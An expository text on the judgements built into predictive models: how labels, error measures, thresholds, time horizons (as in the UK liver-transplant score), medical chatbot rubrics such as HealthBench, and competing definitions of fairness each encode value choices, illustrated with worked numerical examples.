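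A unanimity rule suits a team looking for norms that everybody shares. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) tests AI assistants that fill in forms and should reveal only what the form needs. Eight people judged which pieces of information were necessary for which forms, and the researchers counted an item as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed. Where the researchers could identify an existing norm that applied, it overrode the eight people's answers. About a quarter of the final labels were "unsure". Requiring unanimity is a reasonable caution for a privacy assistant, but in the snoring app it would let one relaxed student prevent a warning.

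*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) places such choices on a spectrum from letting only trained people label, as with medical diagnoses, to counting everyone's view, as when a community sets its own rules. A majority vote is nearer the second end because it weights every labeller equally. The paper also counts lived experience as a form of expertise, which fits the knee study, where the patients knew something about their knees that the radiologists didn't. A project can need both kinds of authority, such as a sleep specialist to judge whether a sleeper's airway closed and the sleeper to judge whether the night left them exhausted.

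### Past admissions decisions and a rubric

Many teams don't ask anyone to label cases, because they treat an organisation's past decisions as labels. A university that wants to rank applicants can train a model on the scores its admissions officers gave in earlier years. If the officers favoured men, the model will learn to favour men too.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried to prevent this by changing the model's inputs. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then biased them by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. Because they had the original scores, they could measure how much harm the added bias did.

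The usual method turns each application's text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. To test a model for bias, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues, and compared the two predictions. In theory, the average difference is

baseline difference + 2b × D

where D is how much more likely the male version looks to belong to a man, judging by the embedding. D was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, and the baseline was −0.64, a slight advantage for women. With b = 2, the same application would therefore score about 3 points higher if it seemed to come from a man. At the largest value of b, 2.5, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants.

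Even with names and pronouns removed before the embedding was made, a model could still tell men's applications from women's with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.996 for the full text.

Isley and colleagues instead use a rubric, a list of 396 things that the officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and the strength of a recommendation. A language model reads each application and fills in the rubric. A second model then learns from the corrupted scores how much weight to give each item. It can't easily favour applicants for being men, because gender is hard to predict from the completed rubric (an AUC of 0.62).

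The rubric model showed almost no bias in the male and female versions at any value of b. Of the methods compared, it also chose the group with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores. A model given both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the corrupted scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately. The cost model followed the same pattern, improving when researchers removed past spending. Goel worked on both studies.

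The rubric also reflects assumptions about what is worth recording about an applicant. Of its 396 items, 335 come from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The number of items doesn't determine their weight, but the rubric can describe an applicant's calculus grades in far more detail than ten years of running a food bank. The language model also determines what counts as clear writing or a strong endorsement, and the researchers didn't check its answers against those of a different model.

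The officers' idea of merit also shapes both the rubric and the test of it. The researchers based the rubric on the officers' scoring guide, and when a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgement, they looked for relevant facts they had missed. They then judged the result by how well it reproduced the officers' original scores. A rubric built this way should do well on that test, even if the officers overlook something important about good public servants.

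Isley and colleagues partly address this by using a different outcome, the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024. The rubric model again chose students with higher grades than the embedding model did. This is useful evidence that the method doesn't depend on the officers' scores. But it covers only people whom the officers had admitted, and quantitative grades are a narrow measure of success in public policy.

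A rubric also can't correct a prejudice about something it lists. In another experiment, the researchers skewed the scores in favour of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric includes an applicant's subject, so the model learned to reward those subjects. It still treated the male and female versions of an application alike, and it chose more women than the embedding model did. But as the researchers increased this advantage, the model chose applicants with lower original scores, eventually lower than those of the applicants the embedding model chose.

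Leaving the subject out would have prevented that, but a programme may have good reasons to prefer economists. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what admissions should reward, for example on how much leadership experience should count. People can read a rubric and argue about it, which they can't do with a thousand unnamed numbers. They would still have to check the learned weights, since including public service in the rubric doesn't guarantee that it will raise an applicant's score.

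## Setting the objective, the threshold and the measure of success

After a team has agreed on a target and collected its labels, it still has to choose how to measure error during training, which scores lead to action, and how to test whether the model is good enough. Software usually supplies defaults, so a team can make all three choices without discussing them.

Even the measure of error can change what a model predicts. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, and five similar patients stayed for 0, 1, 1, 3 and 20 days. If training minimises the average squared error, the best prediction for the next patient is the mean, 5 days. If it minimises the average absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 1 day. Squaring makes one error of 15 days count as much as 225 errors of one day, which pulls the prediction towards the long stay. A hospital deciding how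 many beds to open needs the mean, since multiplying it by the number of patients gives the total days of stay. The median is more useful to a patient who asks when they will probably go home.

### How bad is a missed case?

Suppose the snoring app's score is calibrated, so that about 15 of every 100 users with a score of 0.15 have sleep apnea. Let p be the score, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a case (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Warning a user has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the warning is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The app should therefore warn the user when

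(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the cutoff is

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

| A missed case is as bad as | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.5 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.2 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.1 |
| 99 false alarms | 0.01 |

Warning all 100 users with a score of 0.15 would cause 85 false alarms, and staying silent would miss 15 cases. If a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the 15 misses are as bad as 135 false alarms, and the app should warn these users. If it counts four times as much, the misses are only as bad as 60 false alarms, and the app should stay silent.

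Many programs answer "yes" by default when the score passes 0.5. With a calibrated score, that threshold is right only if failing to warn a person with sleep apnea is exactly as bad as worrying a healthy one. Few doctors would say the two are equally bad, but a team that keeps the default builds that judgement into its app.

Anyone who knows the cutoff t can calculate how much weight it gives a missed case relative to a false alarm, because C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. A team that chose 0.3 because it seemed to work well in testing is treating a missed case as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors and patients can debate that ratio much more easily than a cutoff of 0.3.

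The user, the clinic and the company may not agree on how many false alarms to accept for each missed case avoided. A false alarm means a week of worry for the user and an overnight study for the clinic, but it has little effect on the company. A missed case may lead to the user having a stroke. A lorry driver who could lose a licence over a diagnosis may weigh the two errors differently from a retired neighbour. The team can't get the ratio from the recordings, so it should ask users and sleep doctors before leaving the decision to whichever engineer sets the cutoff. It may also need two cutoffs, a lower one for the tip about sleeping position and a higher one for the urgent message.

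When a programme has few places, the budget often sets the cutoff. If the hospital in the health-cost audit got more money and lowered its enrolment cutoff from the 97th percentile to the 94th, it would be acting as though missing a patient had become worse, although nothing about the patients had changed.

A team can also count the same cost twice. Some teams make true cases count more heavily during training, so that the model misses fewer of them. If each true case counts w times, a model that would have given a user the score p will instead tend to give

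s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 9, a user whose real chance of apnea is 0.1 gets a score of 0.5, so the default cutoff of 0.5 is now right for a nine-to-one ratio. But if a colleague who doesn't know about the weighting lowers the cutoff to 0.1, the app will warn everyone whose real chance is above about 0.012. The team would then be treating a missed case as 81 times as bad as a false alarm without anyone having chosen that ratio.

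A success criterion such as an AUC of at least 0.7 leaves all of this unstated. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a model can meet the criterion before anybody has discussed how much harm a missed case does.

### Five years in the liver-transplant score

A formula for risk or benefit also needs a period over which to count. The maths tutoring company's data scientist, whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed, chose this period by asking what a change to the lessons could plausibly affect. That was pupils' end-of-year results for a large set of changes, and their work on a single question or lesson for a small one. In the UK, the choice to count over five years affects who gets a liver transplant.

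NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began matching livers to adult patients nationally in March 2018. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it expected the new system to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available after a donor's brain death, a program ranks patients by their Transplant Benefit Score. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to individual transplant centres, according to a 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant paper.

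The score is the difference between how long a patient would be expected to live with the liver and without it, counting only the next five years:

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Here S₁(t) is the chance that the patient is alive t years from now with a transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without one. On a graph, the benefit is the area between the two survival curves up to the five-year mark.

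Two invented patients show what the limit does.

| | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with one | 30 | 10 |
| Gain, counting 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| Gain, counting 20 years | 17 | 9 |

With a limit of five years, the man gets the liver. With a limit of 20, the woman does.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities object that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. They quote researchers who found that the score could favour older patients who weren't ill enough to join the waiting list over many younger patients with severe disease. The researchers calculated scores using data from patients assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. The table gives the median scores in days.

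| Age | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

The maximum predicted survival is five years, or 1,826 days, and both groups' predictions with a transplant are close to it. The score can therefore barely reflect that a 30-year-old may live for decades.

The limit doesn't explain the whole difference. The model also predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, although the two groups had the same median severity on the UK's standard scale. Some of this predicted gap may be real, since older people are often frailer, but some may come from the waiting-list records, which don't show how long patients who received a transplant would have lived without it.

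Counting a longer period would instead favour younger patients, and when the scheme began there was too little long-term data to support it. The man in the example may also die before another liver arrives, while the woman can probably wait. The American and Eurotransplant systems, by contrast, don't give priority to older patients.

The scheme has also caused difficulties for patients with liver cancer. Their livers often work better than those of other patients on the list, so a model may predict that they can wait, even though the tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. A short time limit also leaves out any years of life they would gain after it. A 2020 NHS Blood and Transplant paper recorded its monitoring committee's concern about the number of livers that the scheme was offering these patients. A letter in *The Lancet* in March 2023 was titled "Implausible algorithm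 output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme". The charities understand that NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm to deal with an unintended consequence for cancer patients, and asked whether the change had worked.

The scheme's defenders point to its results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. This is a considerable achievement, as the charities acknowledge. But neither measure would show the harm to a young patient who survives a long wait in very poor health. One patient who waited more than three years told the charities, "I wasn't living; I was existing," yet the formula counts each day of that wait as a full day of life.

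Updating the score involved further choices. When statisticians tried to update the original models, which dated from 2014, unexpected results led them to examine which years' patients the baseline model used. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in 2021 that its liver advisory group had agreed to use patients registered from 2013 to 2016 as the baseline. New estimates came into use in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion by its committees, the organisation set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, so that it wouldn't affect their place in the queue, even though it describes the factor as statistically significant.

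An official review proposed larger changes. *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, describes the draft recommendations. They included a score based on need that would take account of quality of life, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, and a way for patients to appeal. The reviewers admitted that nobody has a well-tested measure of quality of life for this purpose. The charity was concerned that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, would help lead the work of putting it into practice.

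### An essay scorer that almost never gave a six

The measure of success can also conflict with what a system is for. The essay-scoring developer whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed first tuned the software, which gave marks from 1 to 6, to quadratic weighted kappa. This was the most prominent measure in the field, and it compares the software's marks with a human marker's:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

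A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version that did best gave twos, threes, fours and fives, but almost never a six. Some pupils rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get a six.

Squaring the differences is probably part of the reason. Suppose human markers have a 50% chance of giving an essay a 6, a 30% chance of giving it a 5 and a 20% chance of giving it a 4. If the software gives it a 6, the expected squared difference is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1. If it gives a 5, the expected squared difference is only 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. The 5 therefore has the lower expected penalty, even though the 6 is more likely to be right. The formula's denominator gives some credit for using the whole scale, but apparently not enough to offset this.

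A researcher estimating a school's average could accept software that almost never gives a six, because few essays deserve one and a five is only one mark away. But a pupil on a fortieth draft is aiming for the top mark, which the software had made almost impossible to reach. The developer switched to a measure that balanced accuracy with some chance of a perfect score. This made the software better for teaching, though the case for the change rested on the pupils' behaviour rather than on any accuracy figure.

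### How HealthBench defines a good answer

Chatbot developers have to define success without a single correct answer for each case. Many replies could help someone who writes that their chest hurts, for example. One solution is to write a list of criteria for each question and have a second language model, called a judge, decide which criteria an answer meets.

OpenAI released the best-known medical test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries positive points for something desirable or negative points for an error or danger. It also belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, awareness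 of context, quality of communication, and following instructions. The score for one answer is

score = points for all criteria met / highest possible positive points

and a model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Adding up points lets an answer's strengths offset its faults. Suppose an answer to the chest-pain question earns 8 points for urging the user to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining possible causes, 4 for asking about medicines and 3 for plain language, and loses 7 for recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 8/20, or 40%. An answer that does all four but also recommends the dangerous dose scores 13/20, or 65%. The second answer would score lower than the first only if the penalty exceeded 12 points. The separate thresholds in the capability version of the snoring app avoid this problem.

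Averaging across answers has a similar effect. The survey reports that performance on HealthBench is a third lower in the worst case than on average. A user who asks about an emergency only once may get one of the bad answers.

HealthBench counts health advice as good if it contains what physicians think it should. This is a sensible starting point and far closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam, but the score doesn't measure whether a user understood the answer, acted on it or got better. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights without giving a clear reason and that HealthBench has no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* derives its criteria from published guidelines instead. That makes the criteria easier to trace, but the committees that write guidelines also have to decide which outcomes matter and how much risk is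 acceptable.

The definition of success matters more once developers train models on it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use rubric scores as rewards during training, which turns the success criterion into the objective. The paper cites evidence that this can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Dangerous errors that cost no points

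Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer gets worse. They took answers by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and had another model insert one of 13 kinds of medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

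Most often, both versions got the same score. On HealthBench, the original beat the damaged version in 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half (chance would give 50%). On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built from clinicians' real chats, the result was close to chance. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample, so its judge has fewer facts to check.

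Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion mentioned the fact that had changed. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cutoffs were among the errors they missed most often, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that these errors could affect care. A rubric's author can anticipate that a chatbot might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but can't list every wrong number it might give.

Checking claims against web searches caught about 78% of the inserted errors in 380 pairs with tied scores. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but some of these flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified those answers. The inserted errors may also differ from the ones models make naturally. The experiment shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence of safety, though it can't show how often a chatbot endangers its users.

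### One criterion or three?

The wording of a criterion can change a score even when doctors agree about its content. Suppose an answer earns 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 6. With a separate 2-point criterion for each sign, the same answer would get 2.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria that combined several items and had the same judge mark the same answers again. In the affected HealthBench Professional conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100. Splitting "all of" criteria, which give no credit for a partial answer, raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, so the wording matters little when choosing between them, but it could change whether a model meets a hospital's minimum score.

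Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting criteria, but they concede that the original wording may be what the author intended. Knowing one warning sign might be enough to send a patient to hospital, or the patient might need to know all three. Choosing between the two versions requires medical judgement.

They also used five language models to look for other flaws. In 89% of the conversations, a majority of the models marked the rubric as missing a criterion that the user's question required. That figure is uncertain because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were flawed.

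### Moving a rubric to another country

HealthBench's criteria also contain assumptions about health care. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to identify conversations and criteria that might not suit Japan. Hisada and colleagues then had Japanese doctors revise 79 conversations, starting from a language model's drafts. They replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119, references to an insurer's list of approved clinics with Japanese screening services, and the American Heart Association's blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. Some criteria needed new logic. If only the drug's name had been changed, one criterion would have penalised a true statement about the ingredients of a Japanese cough syrup.

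The researchers tested 18 models on both their version and a plain machine translation. The rankings were similar, but 17.7% of the judge's decisions on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when it simply marked answers again. A developer who looked only at the ranking would miss this. Even with a local rubric, pairs of Japanese doctors agreed on whether an answer met a criterion only about 76% of the time.

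HealthBench now has many successors, and they differ in where their criteria come from.

| Benchmark | Cases | Criteria | Source of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 clinicians' chats | 1,135 | Physicians |
| LiveMedBench | 2,756 online consultations | 16,702 | Automatic generation |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 conversations in 11 languages | 5,262 | Experts |
| JHealthBench-L | 79 consultations | 1,022 | HealthBench, revised by Japanese doctors |

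Smaller projects make similar commitments. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses 184 criteria, each labelled by one expert and based mainly on British and American guidance. Hisada and colleagues also mention KampoBench, which covers traditional Japanese Kampo medicine. A good answer on KampoBench could differ from a good answer on HealthBench in ways that translation would not remove.

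### What 445 benchmarks measure

The problem extends well beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its 29 reviewers looked for evidence of construct validity, such as a clear definition of what the benchmark is meant to measure and tasks that represent all of it.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
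|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses a language model as judge, at least partly | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% defined something contested, such as "harmlessness". So only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

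The reviewers also had to make judgements, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and it stops before HealthBench appeared.

A missing definition is easier to spot than a task that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that some developers use to test models. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could get a perfect score without showing that it can handle awkward numbers. If a developer reported that score as "mathematical reasoning", their measure would have a limit that came from an exam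 designed for teenagers working by hand.

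## Choosing a definition of fairness

A model can meet its success criterion on average and still work much worse for some groups than for others. To check for this, a team has to decide which groups to compare and what should be equal between them. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reviews the definitions of fairness used for health models. Some compare groups, some compare individuals, and some look at the causes behind a prediction. Three of the best-known compare groups, and each expresses a different moral idea.

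### Equal selection, equal errors or equal meaning

If the snoring app's team wants it to be fair to women and men, they could require equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, which means the app must warn the same share of women as of men. The moral idea is that groups should share a benefit or a burden equally, whatever their records look like. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) compares this with the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended them. American regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 75%, which suggests discrimination because it is below four-fifths.

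The law lets an employer defend a gap in selection rates as a business necessity, but a formula that requires equal rates has no exceptions. For example, a model that predicts physical strength would be useless if it had to select men and women equally often.

Equalized odds, or equal error rates, takes into account whether people actually have apnea. The app must miss the same share of women with apnea as of men with apnea, and wrongly warn the same share of women without apnea as of men without it. The moral idea is that two people in the same condition should run the same risk of a mistake.

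Calibration within groups means that a score stands for the same risk in every group, so a score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance of apnea for both women and men. The moral idea is that people with equal risks should get equal treatment. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, favour this kind of criterion because a single cutoff then applies the same standard to everybody. They add that even the best possible model can fail the other two tests when the groups differ.

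For a yes-or-no warning, the closest equivalent to calibration is equal positive predictive value (PPV), which means that the same share of warnings is right in both groups. Equal PPV is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing.

In medicine, the choice can depend on which mistake does the most harm. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, quote a medical team's reasons for each option. If a missed diagnosis is the main danger, the model should find the same share of sick people in every group. If false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies, the share of healthy people who get a false alarm should be the same in every group. If alerts are wrong more often for one group, doctors may learn to ignore them for that group, which is a reason to equalise positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

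### Why a team can't have all three

Suppose the team tests the app on 600 women and 600 men, and apnea is more common among the men. In each group, the app finds 70% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings are right.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have apnea | 180 (30%) | 300 (50%) |
| Correctly warned | 126 | 210 |
| Wrongly warned | 84 | 140 |
| All warned | 210 (35%) | 350 (58%) |
| Healthy people wrongly warned | 84 of 420 (20%) | 140 of 300 (47%) |

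A healthy man is more than twice as likely as a healthy woman to get a false alarm, although the app finds cases equally well in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable. This follows from an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people the app wrongly warns. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sick people it correctly warns. The base rate (p) is the share of the group that is sick.

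The identity follows from the share of the group that the app correctly warns, which is p × TPR. For each correct warning there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the app wrongly warns a share p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Dividing this by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the app makes no false alarms or finds no cases.

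The team could reduce the men's false positive rate to 20%, but it would have to give up something else. If the app still found 70% of the men with apnea, 78% of its warnings to men would be correct, compared with 60% of its warnings to women. To keep the share of correct warnings to men at 60%, the app would have to find only 90 of the 300 men with apnea.

A more accurate model makes the conflict less serious. If 90% of warnings were right in both groups, the false positive rates would be 3% for women and 8% for men. The gap would remain but affect far fewer people.

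The conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS, the reoffending tool. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were more likely than white ones to have a high-risk score. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both sides had accurate figures but used different definitions of fairness.

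### Do the records show a real difference?

The base rates in the identity come from a team's labels, so bad records may cause part of the conflict. If clinics missed apnea more often in women than in men, the true rates could be closer together than the recorded 30% and 50%.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two assumptions that people make about differences between groups in recorded data. "What you see is what you get" means that the records accurately reflect the quality they are meant to measure, so a recorded difference is real. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike in that quality, so a recorded difference must come from distortion in the records. These assumptions contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*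 (2022) points out.

Friedler and colleagues give the example of college admissions. A college that wants to admit able students can't observe ability, so it uses school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. If it assumes that these measures reflect ability, it can use them to compare applicants. But there is evidence that some of the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African American students. A college that attributes the whole gap in scores between groups to such problems would want to admit the same share of each group.

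People can also accept "we're all equal" as a moral rule rather than a fact. A college may believe that applicants from one group are less well prepared, but that bad schools are to blame and the difference shouldn't count against the applicants. Friedler and colleagues connect this with the work of John Roemer, who asks at what point in life society should equalize opportunities, and from what point people should be held responsible for their own choices. A college that wants to reward achievement by the age of 18 has a different construct from one that wants to reward the potential people were born with, and the two may need different assumptions.

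The fairness a team can guarantee depends on what it assumes about its records and the groups it compares. If the records are accurate, the team can treat similar people similarly by giving similar results to people with similar records. If the groups are equal in the quality being measured, giving them equal results prevents discrimination between them. But if a college equalises results between groups that differ in ability, some members of the abler group will lose places to less able applicants.

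Yeom and Tschantz turn the two assumptions into a choice between criteria. They start from the principle that a model shouldn't make a difference between groups larger than it really is:

gap in the share selected ≤ gap in the construct

The "we're all equal" view assumes that groups do not differ in the construct, so their selection rates have to be equal. The "what you see is what you get" view assumes that the recorded gap between groups is the true one. In that case, the gap in selection rates provably never exceeds the recorded gap if the model has equal error rates across groups.

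Equal PPV does not give this protection. In the snoring example, the gap in warnings is 23 percentage points (58% against 35%), although the gap in apnea is only 20 points. If, in both groups, the app wrongly warned 20% of healthy people and still found 70% of cases, the gap in warnings would be 10 points. A model could even warn 10 of the women and 590 of the men and still have equal PPV, if half of those it warned in each group had apnea.

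*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) links equal calibration to the belief that records are accurate. So a team that trusts its records loses the main reason to require equal selection rates, but it still has to choose between equal error rates and calibration. The choice depends on whether the team cares more about the size of the gap between groups or about applying the same standard to each person.

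Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often exactly true, so they also propose a compromise. The team estimates α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, and lets the selection rates differ by at most α times that gap. If half of the 20-point gap in apnea were real, the share of men warned could exceed the share of women warned by up to 10 points. If α = 0, the selection rates must be equal.

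The app's team can't estimate α from the labels it distrusts, but it could do so by offering sleep studies to a random sample of women and men. For a vaguer construct like ability, people may never agree on α, but they would at least be arguing about how much of the difference is real.

### Passing on arrests and failing on offences

Equal error rates and calibration are usually tested against a recorded outcome, so a model can pass because the record is biased. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of arrest records, which are a distorted measure of reoffending if police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, as some evidence suggests.

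Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods are equally likely to reoffend, but the police catch 75% of reoffenders in one and 50% in the other, and never arrest an innocent person. People with a 40% chance of reoffending would then have a 30% chance of arrest in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a 20% chance in the lightly policed one.

If equal numbers of these people come from each neighbourhood, a model that can't distinguish between the neighbourhoods would give them all a score of 0.25. It would fail a calibration test on arrests because its scores would be too low for the heavily policed neighbourhood and too high for the other. But it would treat people with the same risk of reoffending the same way.

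The team might then correct the apparent fault by adding the neighbourhood as a feature. The scores become 0.30 for the heavily policed neighbourhood and 0.20 for the other, and the model passes the test. A court that detained everyone with a score above 0.25 would now detain people from the first neighbourhood and release people from the second, though both groups were equally likely to reoffend. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that making a model fairer as measured by a biased proxy can make it unfair with respect to what the proxy stands for, which here is reoffending.

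A test of equal error rates can mislead in the same way. For example, 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods might reoffend, while the police arrest 30% of people in the heavily policed one and 20% in the other. A model that flags 60% of those later arrested and 20% of everyone else in each neighbourhood passes the test. But it flags 32% of people in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 28% in the other, and this difference comes entirely from policing.

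Mhasawade and colleagues analyse these problems with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, an arrow runs from offending to arrest. If a person's group affects arrest only through offending, arrest is an unbiased proxy by this standard. If the police also treat the groups differently, the diagram needs another path linking group to arrest, and the proxy is biased. Cost was a biased proxy in the health-cost algorithm because Black and White patients with the same illnesses had different costs.

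The diagrams also show that if a model fails a calibration comparison on an unbiased proxy that is an effect of the construct, it also fails on the construct. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. A team should therefore repeat its fairness test on several outcomes and investigate any differences in the results. To decide which outcome to trust, the team needs to know how people made the records.

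### Which groups to compare

A team can find unfairness only between the groups it compares. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI published from 2020 to 2024, each of which could use several kinds of group.

| Groups compared by | Share of studies |
|---|---|
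| Sex | 67% |
| Race or ethnicity | 64% |
| Age | 36% |
| Insurance | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Education | 7% |
| Any clinical characteristic, such as type of cancer | 14% |
| Scanner or hospital location | 5% |

None of the studies compared disabled people with others, although many laws protect disabled people. None compared people by how well they spoke English, either. The review includes only papers that mention "bias mitigation" and appear in one database, so it may have missed some work. According to the review, the law and the available data probably explain much of the pattern. For example, hospitals usually record a patient's sex but often don't record whether the patient needs an interpreter.

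The researchers also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. One, which they call LabAlert, predicts whether a patient's next blood test will show any change, so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. A clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after recent internal bleeding. Their results might have been stable for days, but doctors would still want to keep testing in case the bleeding returned.

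HeartRead looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to one of its developers, a pattern that suggests the disease in someone of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. Comparing all Black patients with all white patients could easily miss this difference, because few of the patients are young athletes.

SendOff predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients and a clinician worried about people who speak little English and might misunderstand instructions about their medicines. Such a patient could return to hospital because they couldn't read a leaflet, and the tool's data wouldn't show the reason.

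The interviews produced a list of 11 groups that might be at risk. The list shows what people feared, not how the tools performed, and all three cases come from one institution. But Mahamadou and colleagues also cite a test of an approved breast-screening system. The system worked equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups of patients defined by their scans or type of disease, which a test of demographic groups alone would have missed.

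A team can't compare every possible group, and with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance. It makes sense to start by asking patients and staff whom the tool might harm and how, then collect the data needed to check for the most serious harms they describe.

### Equal treatment can still be bad treatment

Suppose a welfare office wrongly investigates half of the honest applicants in every group. Its false positive rates are equal, but few people would call the office fair. All three criteria only compare groups with each other, so none of them limits how badly the office may treat everyone.

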